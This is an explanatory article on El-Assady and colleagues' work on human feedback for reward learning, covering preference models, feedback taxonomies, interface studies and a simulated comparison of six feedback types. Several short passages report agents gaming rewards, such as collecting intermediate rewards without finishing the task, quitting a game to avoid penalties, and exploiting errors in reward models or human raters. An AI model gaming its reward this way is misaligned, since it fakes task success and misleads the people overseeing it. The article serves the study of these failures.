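# Mennatallah El-Assady's work on human feedback for reward learning

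## How agents learn a reward from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI agent when nobody can write its goal down as a formula. People judge, correct or demonstrate behaviour, a learning algorithm estimates from their feedback how good each action is, and the agent trains on that estimate. RLHF is most familiar from language models, where people mostly pick the better of two outputs. Mennatallah El-Assady, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, works with co-authors to expand the kinds of feedback people can give, so that they can also rate, correct or demonstrate behaviour, or describe what matters in it.

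In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and lands in a new state. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot, where camera images and sensor readings capture the state and an action might be turning a joint or putting down a cup. A reward function gives each action in each state a numerical score for how good it is. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A segment is a short run of consecutive states and actions, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a segment or a whole episode. Researchers often discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, three rewards of 1 in a row give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The goal of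 training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

All this requires a reward function, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear which function would measure whether a table is clean. A rough approximation is easy to write, but an agent can then score well on it without doing the job. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mention agents that collected intermediate rewards and never reached the actual goal, and agents that left a game early to avoid negative rewards. Rewarding only final success prevents some of these failures, but then the agent gets so little signal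 that it may hardly learn. The household robot's reward also has to reflect where its owners want the cups to go, which no manufacturer could have put into a formula in advance.

### Three steps

RLHF replaces the handwritten rule with a reward model, a learned estimate of the reward function. First, people give feedback on examples of behaviour. Then a supervised learning algorithm fits the reward model to that feedback. Finally, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, using the reward model's outputs as rewards.

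In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They picked the better clip, called the two equal, or said they could not compare them, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. The contractors took three to five seconds per answer on average. The agents needed human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment, because the reward model supplied the rewards for the rest. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

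The researchers ran the three steps at the same time, so people kept comparing new clips of the policy as it improved. A reward model is an approximation, and feedback on the agent's latest behaviour helped stop the policy from exploiting the model's mistakes. Such feedback does not remove the risk altogether. Kaufmann and colleagues note that an agent may also learn to exploit errors in the judgement of the people giving feedback.

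### From a comparison to a number

A contractor who picks a clip supplies no number, so the second step needs some assumption about how choices depend on rewards. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. For two segments A and B with returns R(A) and R(B), it sets the probability that a person prefers A at

P(A ≻ B) = exp(β·R(A)) / [exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B))]

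If two segments have returns of 3 and 2, and β = 1, the model predicts that the person will prefer the first segment 73% of the time, since exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(2)) ≈ 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4) ≈ 0.73. Only the difference between the returns matters, so returns of 103 and 102 would give the same prediction.

The rationality coefficient β measures "rationality" only in the narrow sense of how reliably a person's choices follow the reward. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to choose either segment. At β = 5 the same two segments give a probability above 99%, and as β goes to infinity the person always picks the segment with the higher return. Because β and the returns appear in the formula only as a product, doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the predictions unchanged. It is therefore impossible to tell from comparisons alone whether a person is judging small reward differences carefully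 or large ones carelessly.

To fit the reward model, the algorithm uses the formula in reverse, inferring rewards from the recorded choices. It starts with arbitrary rewards and predicts each choice. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the first segment and 1.31 if they chose the second. The algorithm then adjusts the model to lower the total penalty over all comparisons. Although each judgement covers a whole clip, the model learns a reward for every step because similar steps recur in many clips with different outcomes.

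Under the formula, errors become extremely rare when the difference in return is large, but tired or distracted people still make them. Christiano and colleagues accounted for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%.

### Reward-rational choice

Bradley–Terry covers comparisons. A demonstration or a hand pushing a robot arm aside does not look like a choice between two clips, and for years researchers built separate methods for each kind of input. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed to treat them all as choices. On their account a person who gives feedback picks one option from a set, and picks it approximately in proportion to the exponential of its reward. To apply the idea to a feedback type, a researcher has to specify the set of options, written C, and a grounding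 function ψ that ties each option to behaviour of the robot. The probability of option c is then

P(c) = exp(β·R(ψ(c))) / the sum of exp(β·R(ψ(c′))) over every option c′ in C

If an option corresponds to a range of possible behaviours, the expected return over that range takes the place of R.

In a comparison, C contains the two segments on the screen. Each option is already a piece of behaviour, so ψ changes nothing, and the sum has two terms, so the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. In a demonstration, ψ again changes nothing, but C contains every course of behaviour the person could have shown. If there were only four routes across a room, with returns of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and β = 1, a person would demonstrate the best route with probability 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4 + 2.7 + 1), or 64%.

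A demonstration can rule out more candidate rewards than a comparison because the person chooses it over many alternatives at once. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a small grid that has a rug in it. The unknown reward has three parts: staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. If a person compares a path over the rug with a path around it and picks the path around, that rules out rewards that make crossing the rug good, but it gives no information about the goal, since both paths end there. A demonstration of the path around the rug is also chosen over paths that never reach the goal and paths that graze the rug's edge, so it rules out rewards that make the goal bad or a dirty rug good.

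The grounding function is useful when the feedback is not itself behaviour. Someone who switches a robot off, for example, has chosen between pressing the off button and leaving it alone. Jeon and colleagues map pressing the button to the robot's path up to that moment followed by standing still, and leaving it alone to the path the robot was about to take. A learning algorithm can then treat the button press as a comparison between the two paths.

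The weak point is that nobody observes the set of options when the person chooses implicitly. When a learner driver parks crookedly, most of the straighter ways of parking were beyond the driver's skill, so an algorithm that assumes they were available will conclude that the driver likes parking crookedly. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong set can lead to worse estimates of the reward. Their formalism has nonetheless become the common framework for work on several feedback types, including that of El-Assady's group. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) use it for the relative types among the six that they simulate. They begin with β at infinity, which means that the simulated person makes no mistakes.

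### Objections to the noise model, and a tool for studying people

El-Assady began her work on the subject by objecting to the exponential formula itself, also called the Boltzmann distribution. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argued that human feedback differs from a correct judgement by more than random noise. Feedback is personal, because an expert can give a near-optimal demonstration where a novice can perhaps only judge one. It depends on context, since a doctor may weigh the output of an AI system more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. It also changes over time, as people learn how the system behaves or lose energy and motivation.

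Random errors (noise) tend to cancel out as data accumulates, but systematic errors (bias) do not. For example, a person might remember only the second half of each clip. If clip A earns 3 in its first half and nothing in its second, and clip B earns nothing and then 2, this person will reliably choose B even though A has the higher return. No positive value of β predicts this preference. A reward model fitted to such choices will learn to undervalue whatever happened early in clip A, and more comparisons from the same person will reinforce the mistake.

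Others had noticed the problem. Lindner and El-Assady discuss B-Pref, a benchmark that simulates people who make systematic mistakes, skip some comparisons or give too much weight to what they saw last. They call it a promising step but object that its simulated errors are not based on the psychology of cognitive biases or on data from people. Their own work is a position paper, also without data. It sets out 18 research questions, such as how far a system should trust a particular user's answers, but offers no replacement for the formula. They also acknowledge that the simple models are popular because they keep learning tractable, and that realistic ones will probably make learning harder.

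Other researchers provided experimental support the same year. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) introduced a model that allows for consistent deviations from the best behaviour, and the model predicted people's actions better than the standard formula did. The paper concludes that if the standard formula cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, nobody can use it to infer an unknown reward from what people do.

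Answering the 18 questions would require studies with human participants, and few tools could collect several types of feedback in one experiment. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) built *RLHF-Blender* to do this. Its interface shows a participant recorded episodes of an agent's behaviour and offers five ways to respond. The participant can rate an episode with a slider, drag episodes into an order of preference, pick a moment and enter a better action, demonstrate the task from scratch, or brush over the parts of an image that matter. The software converts each response into a standard record of what the feedback is about and what information it carries, then uses the record to train a reward model. It also logs every interaction so researchers can later check, for example, whether a participant gave the same answer twice.

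Metz and colleagues also suggest treating β as a weighted sum of contributions from the feedback type, the task, the stage of training and other factors, which would let the estimate vary from person to person and hour to hour. Ghosal and colleagues had earlier suggested estimating a separate β for each feedback type, in a calibration phase where the experimenters know the true reward. The weighted sum partly addresses the 2022 critique, though perhaps less than it appears to. A lower β moves every prediction closer to 50%, but it never predicts that someone will consistently prefer the worse clip, so this version would also fail for the forgetful viewer. RLHF-Blender contributed an instrument and a way of recording feedback, but the weighted sum was a simplifying assumption with no measurements behind it, and the team had not yet run a large user study when the paper appeared.

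The team behind these papers is small and fairly stable. Yannick Metz, first author of the 2023, 2024 and 2025 papers, has been a research associate at the University of Konstanz since May 2021, according to the university's page *Dr. Yannick Metz*. Metz names Daniel Keim of Konstanz and El-Assady as doctoral supervisors. Keim also co-wrote RLHF-Blender. David Lindner, who wrote the 2022 paper with El-Assady, earned a doctorate at ETH Zurich on the algorithmic side of RLHF and is now a researcher at Google DeepMind, according to the title of Lindner's personal web page. Raphaël Baur of ETH has been a co-author since 2023 and is first author of *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), which presents the group's latest method.

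El-Assady's background is in data visualisation and text analysis, which helps explain the attention to interfaces in these papers. The ETH Board appointed her tenure-track assistant professor of computer science at ETH Zurich, as announced in *10 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2023). She directs the Interactive Visualization and Intelligence Augmentation Lab there and is a core faculty member of the ETH AI Center, according to SNF Nostos' profile *Menna El-Assady*. In 2024 Metz, Lindner, Baur and El-Assady expanded RLHF-Blender's six-dimension recording scheme into a framework with nine dimensions of feedback and seven qualities for judging it.

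## The 2024 framework: nine dimensions and seven qualities of feedback

Metz and colleagues published the framework in November 2024 as a working paper. To derive it from existing work, a core group of four went through 18 papers and then 22, held a session with six experts, and finally classified 141 papers, the oldest from 1996. The researchers' three criteria were that the dimensions should be exhaustive (every known kind of feedback has a place), orthogonal (a choice on one dimension does not fix the choice on another), and relevant to the design of real systems.

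### From raw measurement to feedback value

A person's feedback reaches the system as raw measurements, such as a mouse click, the position of a slider, a recorded sentence or the force of a hand on a robot's arm. A translation algorithm φ turns these measurements, m, into a target T and a feedback value r:

φ(m) = (T, r)

The target is the behaviour or features that the feedback is about. It can range from one action in one state to every possible course of behaviour. The value is usually a number, but for a comparison it is a relation such as "better than".

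If a household robot lays a wet mop on the carpet and its owner says "not there", the algorithm has to infer that the words refer to the robot's last action, which is the target, and that they express disapproval, which a sentiment classifier might encode as −1. It can get either inference wrong. A click on a rating scale needs hardly any interpretation, because the system has a record of which clip was on the screen and the rating is already a number. Most machine-learning researchers assume feedback that is this easy to interpret.

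Besides the target and the value, the system records context, such as how long the person hesitated, how much they know about the task, and what they had just seen. Designers can give this context to the reward model as an extra input, or train separate reward models for different groups of users. The target serves much the same purpose as the grounding function in reward-rational choice, but the separate record of context is new. It lets designers account for the differences between people and situations that Lindner and El-Assady pointed out in 2022.

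### The nine dimensions

Two examples show how the classification works. In the first, a user clicks the thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer without being asked. In the second, a robot is carrying a full cup past a laptop, and the owner pushes the robot's arm onto a wider path around it.

| Dimension | Question and options | Thumbs-up | Push on the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does the person want to evaluate, instruct, describe, or none of these? | evaluate | instruct |
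| Expression form | Can the system use the feedback directly (explicit), or must it interpret it first (implicit)? | explicit | implicit |
| Engagement | Does the person volunteer the feedback (proactive) or respond to a request (reactive)? | proactive | proactive |
| Target relation | Does the person consider one thing alone (absolute) or against another (relative)? | absolute | relative |
| Content level | Is the feedback about an instance of behaviour, a feature, or the circumstances of the feedback itself (meta-level)? | instance | instance |
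| Target actuality | Is the target something the person observed, or is it hypothetical? | observed | unclear |
| Temporal granularity | Does the target cover one state, a segment, an episode or the agent's entire behaviour? | episode | segment |
| Choice set size | Does the person have two options (binary), several (discrete) or infinitely many? | binary | infinite |
| Exclusivity | Is this the single source of reward information, or one of several (mixed)? | single, if the developer uses nothing else | mixed |

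Engagement affects what the thumbs-up means. A user who rates every answer on request provides a fair sample of their opinions. Someone who clicks unprompted probably does so when an answer is unusually good or bad, so a learning algorithm should weigh that click differently. It may also have to treat silence as mild approval.

Content level determines how widely feedback applies. A rating applies to one observed action, whereas the robot owner's preference for blue pillows over green ones applies to every room with pillows in it. If the owner mentions having poor eyesight, that is meta-level feedback. It is a reason to trust the owner's judgements of small objects less, but it gives no information about the reward itself.

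The researchers place 14 established types of feedback on these dimensions, from simple critique to the direction of a person's gaze. The gaps between these types suggest new ones. For example, nearly all relative feedback so far has been evaluation, but people could also rank their own demonstrations or say which of two rules matters more. The group's 2025 experiment includes something close to comparing rules, a simulated preference between two descriptions.

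### Problems with the classification

If the nine dimensions were fully independent, their options would combine in 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 4,608 ways. Many of these combinations cannot occur. Metz and colleagues note that unintentional feedback is implicit by definition, which rules out one combination in eight. They also tie descriptive feedback to the feature level. In their formal definition, meta-level feedback yields only context, so it has no target whose length could be classified. The dimensions are therefore only loosely independent. This matters little to a designer who uses them as a checklist, but it makes it hard for an experimenter to change one dimension while holding the other eight fixed.

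The paper first defines expression form, which is either explicit or implicit, by whether a person gives the feedback deliberately. It then counts gestures and natural language as implicit, although people usually speak and point on purpose. The formal definition fits these examples better. It calls feedback explicit if the system can use the measurement directly and implicit if a statistical model has to interpret it, which makes even a deliberate push on a robot's arm implicit.

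The push has no clear entry under target actuality because the paper classifies corrections in two ways. In discussing corrective feedback, the researchers write that the person has to imagine a hypothetical sequence of actions, but their table of established types and their definition of the dimension both list corrections under observed behaviour. Each classification fits one of the two paths involved in a correction, since the owner observed the path the robot was taking but had to imagine the preferred one. A relative type of feedback needs an entry for each of its targets, but the classification provides only one for the whole.

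There is little evidence that outsiders find the framework sound. The researchers list expert interviews as part of their validation, but the paper's appendices contain only the classified papers and a catalogue of feedback interfaces, not the interview results. Readers can check how the researchers classified a given paper, but not whether independent experts would have classified it the same way.

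The researchers acknowledge that the framework does not cover temporal dynamics and does not fully discuss co-adaptation, in which the person and the agent adjust to each other. They also accept that other ways of dividing up the field may suit other purposes.

### The seven qualities

Earlier papers had used about 40 terms for what makes feedback good or bad, such as richness, fatigue, latency and noise. Metz and colleagues condensed them into seven qualities. The first two in the table concern the person giving feedback, the next two the interface, and the last three the reward model.

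| Quality | Meaning | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | People can communicate what they intend | Offer several feedback types and record which ones people choose |
| Ease | Feedback takes little time and mental effort | Time each response, or use a workload questionnaire |
| Definiteness | The system knows what it has measured and how uncertain the person was | Collect a confidence rating with each response |
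| Context independence | Feedback depends little on the interface, earlier responses or other circumstances | Change the interface and compare the responses |
| Precision | The same person gives similar feedback on the same target each time | Repeat the question and calculate the variance |
| Unbiasedness | Feedback has no systematic error | Compare it with a reference set whose rewards are known |
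| Informativeness | Feedback tells the reward model a lot about how to change | Measure how far disagreement within an ensemble of reward models falls after an update |

Improving one quality can make another worse. For example, ranking five answers is more informative than picking the better of two, because the ranking implies ten pairwise comparisons. But ranking also takes more effort and may be less precise, since the person might order answers of similar quality differently if they repeated the task the next day. The 2024 paper suggests adjusting the number of options as a session goes on.

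The extra effort of judging a larger choice set depends on the task. Kaufmann and colleagues cite Ziegler and colleagues' observation that people doing language tasks spend much of their time learning the context of a question, so it can be worthwhile to collect more judgements from each reading. They also cite a comparison by Askell and colleagues in which ranking performed better than binary choices. The quality of the options matters as well as their number. In a study by Jain and colleagues, choosing the best of the top five candidates was about as useful as picking the first one that beat the current favourite, while choosing the best from a random set was much less informative.

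The researchers use these qualities to derive requirements for the three parts of a feedback system. The user interface should let people evaluate, instruct or describe as they see fit, and should record their uncertainty. A feedback processor should translate the responses, correct for known errors where it can, and choose which behaviour to show next. The reward model should learn jointly from all feedback types and account for their bias and variance.

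Many of the paper's claims about the qualities of each feedback type are conjecture. The researchers hypothesise that people will find instructions and descriptions more expressive than ratings, especially while the agent is still unskilled. They expect comparisons of observed behaviour to be the most consistent type, and demonstrations to vary more because the person has to choose from a vast range of possible behaviour. These guesses are reasonable, but the paper does not test them experimentally. The researchers also suggest that a small choice set may improve precision, which would favour binary feedback over scores. But their survey lists work by Yu and colleagues in which scores could do better than binary feedback once the method took the individual labellers into account.

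A more basic difficulty with precision and unbiasedness is that both assume a person has an internal reward function, which their feedback reflects more or less accurately. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that this assumption is not generally valid. Someone may have no settled view of two answers until a researcher asks for one. If they then choose one answer on Monday and the other on Tuesday, their feedback varies, but neither choice is an error. Experimenters can avoid the difficulty by using a task with a ground-truth reward, but tasks outside the laboratory usually don't have one.

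### Two other classifications

Kaufmann and colleagues classify feedback by six attributes that correspond roughly to dimensions of the 2024 framework: arity (target relation), involvement (target actuality), granularity (temporal granularity), abstraction (content level), explicitness (expression form) and intent, which has the same name in both. They based these attributes on the scheme that Metz and colleagues had published in 2023 with RLHF-Blender, so the overlap does not independently confirm the framework. Their classification has no attribute for engagement or choice set size. It covers exclusivity in part, by separating feedback that can train a reward model on its own from feedback that can only supplement another type.

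Two of their changes would improve the 2024 framework. They add a third option under involvement, "co-generative", for behaviour that the person and the agent produce together. This describes the push on the robot's arm better than "observed" or "hypothetical" does. They also add "literal" intent, for people who are pursuing their own goals. An owner who straightens a cup that the robot left crooked may not be trying to teach it anything. Metz and colleagues would record the intent as "none", but the action still shows how the owner wants the cup to stand.

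The two groups also disagree about individual cases. Kaufmann and colleagues class natural language as explicit, while the 2024 framework classes it as implicit. Kaufmann's group also treats improvements to the agent's behaviour as feedback on a single instance, whereas Metz and colleagues call corrections relative. A system that relies on these labels would need stricter definitions, because even researchers who share most of their categories can apply them differently.

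*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) presents a more recent classification, specific to language models, that first divides feedback by the form of the signal. Ordinal feedback ranks answers, cardinal feedback scores them, and linguistic feedback edits, rewrites or comments on them. Further dimensions are whether the feedback concerns one step or a longer interaction, where it comes from, and whether it covers the final outcome or the steps leading to it.

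The main addition is the source of the feedback. An automatic test of computer code, a language model's judgement and a person's rating can all be scores, but they fail in different ways. The test has little noise but works only where a program can check correctness. The language model is cheap to run at scale, but its judgements may drift from what people want. The 2024 framework records whether there is more than one source but doesn't classify them. It does cover the person giving the feedback in more detail, including whether they volunteered it.

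### Measuring feedback quality with people

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* also measures informativeness, using HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several annotators gave a preference, a score and written comments for each pair of answers. A simple classifier predicted the majority's preference from an individual annotator's feedback. The annotator's own binary preference supplied most of the information, and the score and comments added only a little.

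This result depends heavily on what the classifier had to predict. A vote is naturally a good guide to the majority vote. When the classifier had to predict how strongly an annotator preferred one answer, the comments added 0.89 bits of information beyond the preference itself. Shuffling the comments among annotators reduced this to roughly zero. How informative a type of feedback is therefore depends on what the reward model is supposed to learn.

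El-Assady has since co-authored *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a study that directly measured the accuracy and speed of feedback. It tested an interface that helps people compare two long answers from a language model. GPT-4 breaks each answer into short claims that each contain one piece of information. The interface fades claims that have little to do with the user's question and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. People can still read the full text.

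The researchers recruited 160 native English speakers online. Each participant compared ten pairs of answers, five with DxHF and five with the plain texts side by side, and chose the more helpful answer in each pair. A choice counted as accurate if it matched the label in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences collected by Anthropic. Accuracy was 66.3% with DxHF and 61.6% with the plain texts (p = 0.03). Among the 138 participants who expressed some uncertainty, the gain was 6.4 percentage points (p = 0.006). Comparisons took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF.

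A smaller study with 36 people examined which features helped. Participants gave the full interface an average usefulness rating of 4.31, compared with 3.94 for the version without the links and 3.81 for the version without the fading. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and 63.0% without the fading. With only 108 comparisons per version, these differences amount to one and four accurate choices, too few to show that either feature improves accuracy.

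Before recruiting anyone, Shi and colleagues simulated annotators with the same Boltzmann formula that El-Assady criticised in 2022. Language models scored the answers in 50 pairs, and the formula turned the scores into choices at different values of β. Every version of the claim-by-claim method beat direct comparison when β was below 2, where the simulated annotators chose most erratically. The larger gain among uncertain participants is consistent with this result, although uncertainty and erratic choice are not quite the same.

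"Accuracy" in this study means agreement with earlier human judgements, so a participant with unusual but sincere preferences would count as inaccurate. The measure cannot distinguish low precision from bias, or either from honest disagreement. The interface could also introduce bias, since GPT-4 splits the text into claims. One participant warned that people who read only the claims may miss the overall impression of an answer, and the researchers consider DxHF unsuitable for judging coherence, tone or style. They did not train a language model on the feedback, so it is unknown whether the extra accuracy would produce a better one. Because every participant gave pairwise comparisons, the study compared two ways of presenting the same feedback type and did not test the 2024 paper's conjectures about how different types compare.

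## The 2025 experiment: six types of simulated feedback compared

To find out which types of feedback train good agents, researchers need a large amount of every type, on tasks where they can check how well the agent has learned. Collecting that much from people would be slow and hard to repeat. For *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz and colleagues therefore wrote software that computes six types of feedback. They trained separate reward models on each type, then used those models to train agents.

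The experiment covers ten simulated environments. Six come from the physics simulator MuJoCo (HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Swimmer, Ant, Hopper and Humanoid), and in these the agent learns to move a body forward by controlling its joints. One comes from MetaWorld, a collection of robot-arm tasks, and requires the agent to sweep an object into a hole. In the other three, the agent drives a car on a motorway, through a merge or around a roundabout.

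### How the software generates feedback

The researchers first trained five expert agents per environment on the ground-truth reward and kept the best four. They also saved copies of the agents at earlier stages of training. They then ran 20 of these copies to generate 10,000 segments of both clumsy and skilled behaviour, each up to 50 steps long.

Suppose the discounted returns of these segments range from 0 to 200, with a standard deviation of 50. One segment, in which a robot stumbles, has a return of 87. To rate it, the software divides the range into ten equal intervals. The segment falls in the fifth, from 80 to 100, so its rating is 5 out of 10.

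For a comparison, the software might pair the segment with one that has a return of 112 and label the second one as preferred. It drops pairs whose returns differ by less than 10% of the standard deviation. Here that threshold is 5, so it would drop a pair with returns of 87 and 90.

For a correction, the software puts the robot back in the state where the segment began and lets each of the four experts take over. If the original scored 87 and the experts score 140, 131, 95 and 84, the software records the 140 run as better than the original. If no expert beats the original, it records no correction. A demonstration is the same expert run without the original. To train on it, the researchers paired it with a segment of random behaviour, which worked better in their trials than pairing it with other mediocre behaviour.

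A description gives the average reward for a kind of situation. The software pools all the state-action pairs, up to 500,000, and uses the k-means algorithm to group similar pairs into 10,000 clusters. Each description consists of a cluster's average state, average action and average one-step reward. This is like saying "when the leg is about here and pushes about this hard, the reward is 1.3". A descriptive preference identifies which of two randomly chosen clusters has the higher average reward.

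| Feedback type | What the reward model receives | Training penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A segment and a score from 1 to 10 | Squared error |
| Comparison | Two segments, one marked as better | Bradley–Terry |
| Demonstration | An expert segment, marked as better than a random one | Bradley–Terry |
| Correction | An expert segment, marked as better than the original | Bradley–Terry |
| Description | An average state and action, with a reward | Squared error |
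| Descriptive preference | Two average states and actions, one marked as better | Bradley–Terry |

Squared error trains the model to make its predicted rewards for the steps in a segment add up to the rating. If the rating is 5 and the predictions add up to 3, the penalty is (5 − 3)² = 4. For a description, the model predicts the reward for only one step.

A mismatch between the software and the published training formulas may put ratings and comparisons at a disadvantage. The software discounts later rewards when it computes a return, but the formulas add up the predicted rewards without a discount. This hardly matters in Swimmer, where the discount factor γ is 0.9999. In the driving tasks γ is 0.8, so about 89% of the weight in a 50-step return falls on the first ten steps, while the training formulas weight all 50 equally. Descriptions are unaffected because they concern single steps.

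### Training the agents

The researchers generated five datasets for each environment. They trained the reward models first and then kept them fixed while the agents learned. This is simpler than the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, but no new feedback corrects a reward model if an agent learns to exploit the model's mistakes.

Metz and colleagues scored the agents by the ground-truth reward. For comparison, they also trained some agents directly on that reward and others by behavioural cloning, in which an agent copies the demonstrated actions without learning a reward.

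Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations did best in Swimmer. In three environments, agents trained on some feedback types matched the experts, but in others, such as Swimmer and Ant, agents fell well short of those trained on the ground-truth reward. Across the environments, other feedback types matched or beat comparisons, and the researchers conclude that their results challenge "the presumed superiority of comparative feedback".

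Nearly all the reward models predicted held-out feedback well, so the poor results in Swimmer and Ant are probably not due to a failure to fit the data. However, the ranking of feedback types may depend partly on network design. In preliminary trials on HalfCheetah, the researchers replaced single reward networks with ensembles, which average several predictions. Agents trained on comparisons or descriptions then did as well as agents trained on the ground-truth reward, but agents trained on ratings, demonstrations or corrections got worse. The main experiment used ensembles for all six types.

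### Adding mistakes

These first results assume a simulated person who never makes a mistake. Metz and colleagues then added random errors, using a single noise level to set the size of the errors for all feedback types. They call this level β, the same symbol as the rationality coefficient, but a higher noise level means more errors, while a higher rationality coefficient means fewer.

The software adds a random error to each rating, with a standard deviation of ten times the noise level, and keeps the result between 1 and 10. At a level of 0.1, a rating of 5 will often become a 4 or a 6. For comparisons, it adds errors to the two returns and recalculates the preference. In the example above, the returns span 200 points, so a level of 0.1 means errors with a standard deviation of 20. The preference between the segments worth 87 and 112 then has about a 19% chance of flipping, while a preference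 between segments 100 points apart almost never flips. Corrections and descriptive preferences work the same way. For descriptions, the software adds errors to the clusters' average rewards. For demonstrations, it randomly shifts the recorded states and actions to imitate an imperfect demonstrator.

Descriptions were the most robust to noise. Noise had a large effect on agents trained on descriptions only in the Swimmer environment, where it improved their performance. As noise increased, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their resemblance to the ground-truth reward than those trained on descriptions. Agents in Hopper and HalfCheetah were less sensitive to noise than agents in Swimmer.

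Moderate noise sometimes led to better agents even though it made the reward models less accurate, particularly with corrections. The researchers hypothesize that noise mostly flips preferences between similar segments, so the model learns to rely on pairs that differ clearly.

The way the software adds noise probably explains some of these differences. A noisy demonstration still counts as better than random behaviour, so its label never flips. Each description gets an independent error, and errors in neighbouring clusters partly cancel when the model fits them all. The experiment does not include the systematic errors that Lindner and El-Assady warned about in 2022. For example, someone who wrongly believes that leaning forward is bad would undervalue every cluster in which the robot leans forward.

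### Why accurate reward models did not always train good agents

Metz and colleagues also measured how closely each reward model's predictions correlated with the ground-truth reward on a separate set of data. In the MuJoCo environments, the correlation was high for most feedback types but lower for demonstrations and corrections, which depend on what the experts did. The correlation was only weakly related to how well the agents performed. In Ant, agents did poorly even though the predictions followed the ground-truth reward closely. In Humanoid, the correlations were lower than in the other MuJoCo environments, yet agents came close to expert performance, even with the poorly correlated reward learned from demonstrations. The researchers call this surprising on their project page.

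The Humanoid result is possible because an agent only needs a reward that favours the right behaviour, and many different rewards do. Suppose the ground-truth reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A learned reward might add 5 for every step towards the door and subtract 5 for every step away from it. The two rewards look very different from step to step, but an agent trained on either should walk to the door. A model trained on demonstrations learns to distinguish expert behaviour from random behaviour. Its reward probably rises as the agent becomes more like an expert, even if its values have little relation to the ground-truth reward.

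The opposite failure, as in Ant, can occur because the correlation covers only behaviour like that in the dataset. An agent in training also reaches unfamiliar states, and if the reward model greatly overrates a few of them, the agent will learn to seek them out. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models are well defined only for the kinds of behaviour in the training data, but they do not show that this caused the failure in Ant.

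The problem remains even with a better measure of similarity. In the group's 2026 paper, Baur and colleagues used EPIC distance, which ignores differences like the one in the door example. In one grid world, two of their reward models were almost equally far from the ground-truth reward, at 0.520 and 0.522, but the agents trained on them scored 95.3 and 64.1, where 100 is approximately optimal. Developers therefore cannot rely on a reward model's accuracy alone and also need to test the agent trained on it.

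### Are comparisons really no better?

The experiment gives every feedback type 10,000 instances, but the amount of information in an instance differs by type. A comparison records which of two segments is preferred, so it carries at most one bit. A ten-point rating carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A description gives the average ground-truth reward for a cluster of states and actions, and the 10,000 clusters together cover all the states and actions in the dataset. A reward model trained on descriptions therefore learns from something close to a table of correct rewards. Metz and colleagues do not adjust for these differences in information.

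The comparisons were also rather uninformative. Liu, Pan and colleagues point out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that binary preferences discard ties and lose distinctions such as "slightly better". The 2025 experiment dropped near-ties, so it left out cases where a person could have said that two segments were about equally good.

Information per instance cannot be the whole explanation, because a descriptive preference also carries at most one bit, and this type was among the strongest. The more important difference may be what the feedback is about. When a segment of 50 steps wins a comparison, the reward model has to infer which of the 100 steps in the pair were responsible. A descriptive preference compares one kind of step with another, so the model doesn't have to divide credit among steps. The preliminary trials on HalfCheetah are consistent with this. All their feedback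 concerned single steps, and comparisons trained agents as well as the ground-truth reward did once the researchers used ensembles. If this explanation is right, the experiment mainly supports comparing something other than long segments, rather than abandoning comparisons.

The ranking also depends on how much feedback is available. When Metz and colleagues reduced the number of feedback instances, comparisons still performed relatively well. At the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, one person could make 10,000 comparisons in roughly 8 to 14 hours, but few projects could collect 10,000 demonstrations. Baur and colleagues' 2026 experiments used 1 to 32 demonstrations per environment, alongside 64 to 256 comparisons.

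In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of the amount of feedback mathematically. They assumed that the teacher makes no mistakes and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, then asked how far each type of feedback narrows down the rewards that could explain it. A single demonstration can rule out more rewards than a single comparison, as in the rug example. But if four routes across a room have returns of 3, 2, 1 and 0, demonstrations of the best route never show whether the route worth 1 is better than the route worth 0. Comparing all six pairs of routes shows the complete order.

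With five queries of each type in a small grid world, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most. But Larian and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, comparisons narrow it down further than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. Their analysis does not include ratings or descriptions, so it cannot explain why descriptions did so well in the 2025 experiment. It suggests that the experiment understated the value of demonstrations, since it compared each one with a single random segment rather than with every alternative.

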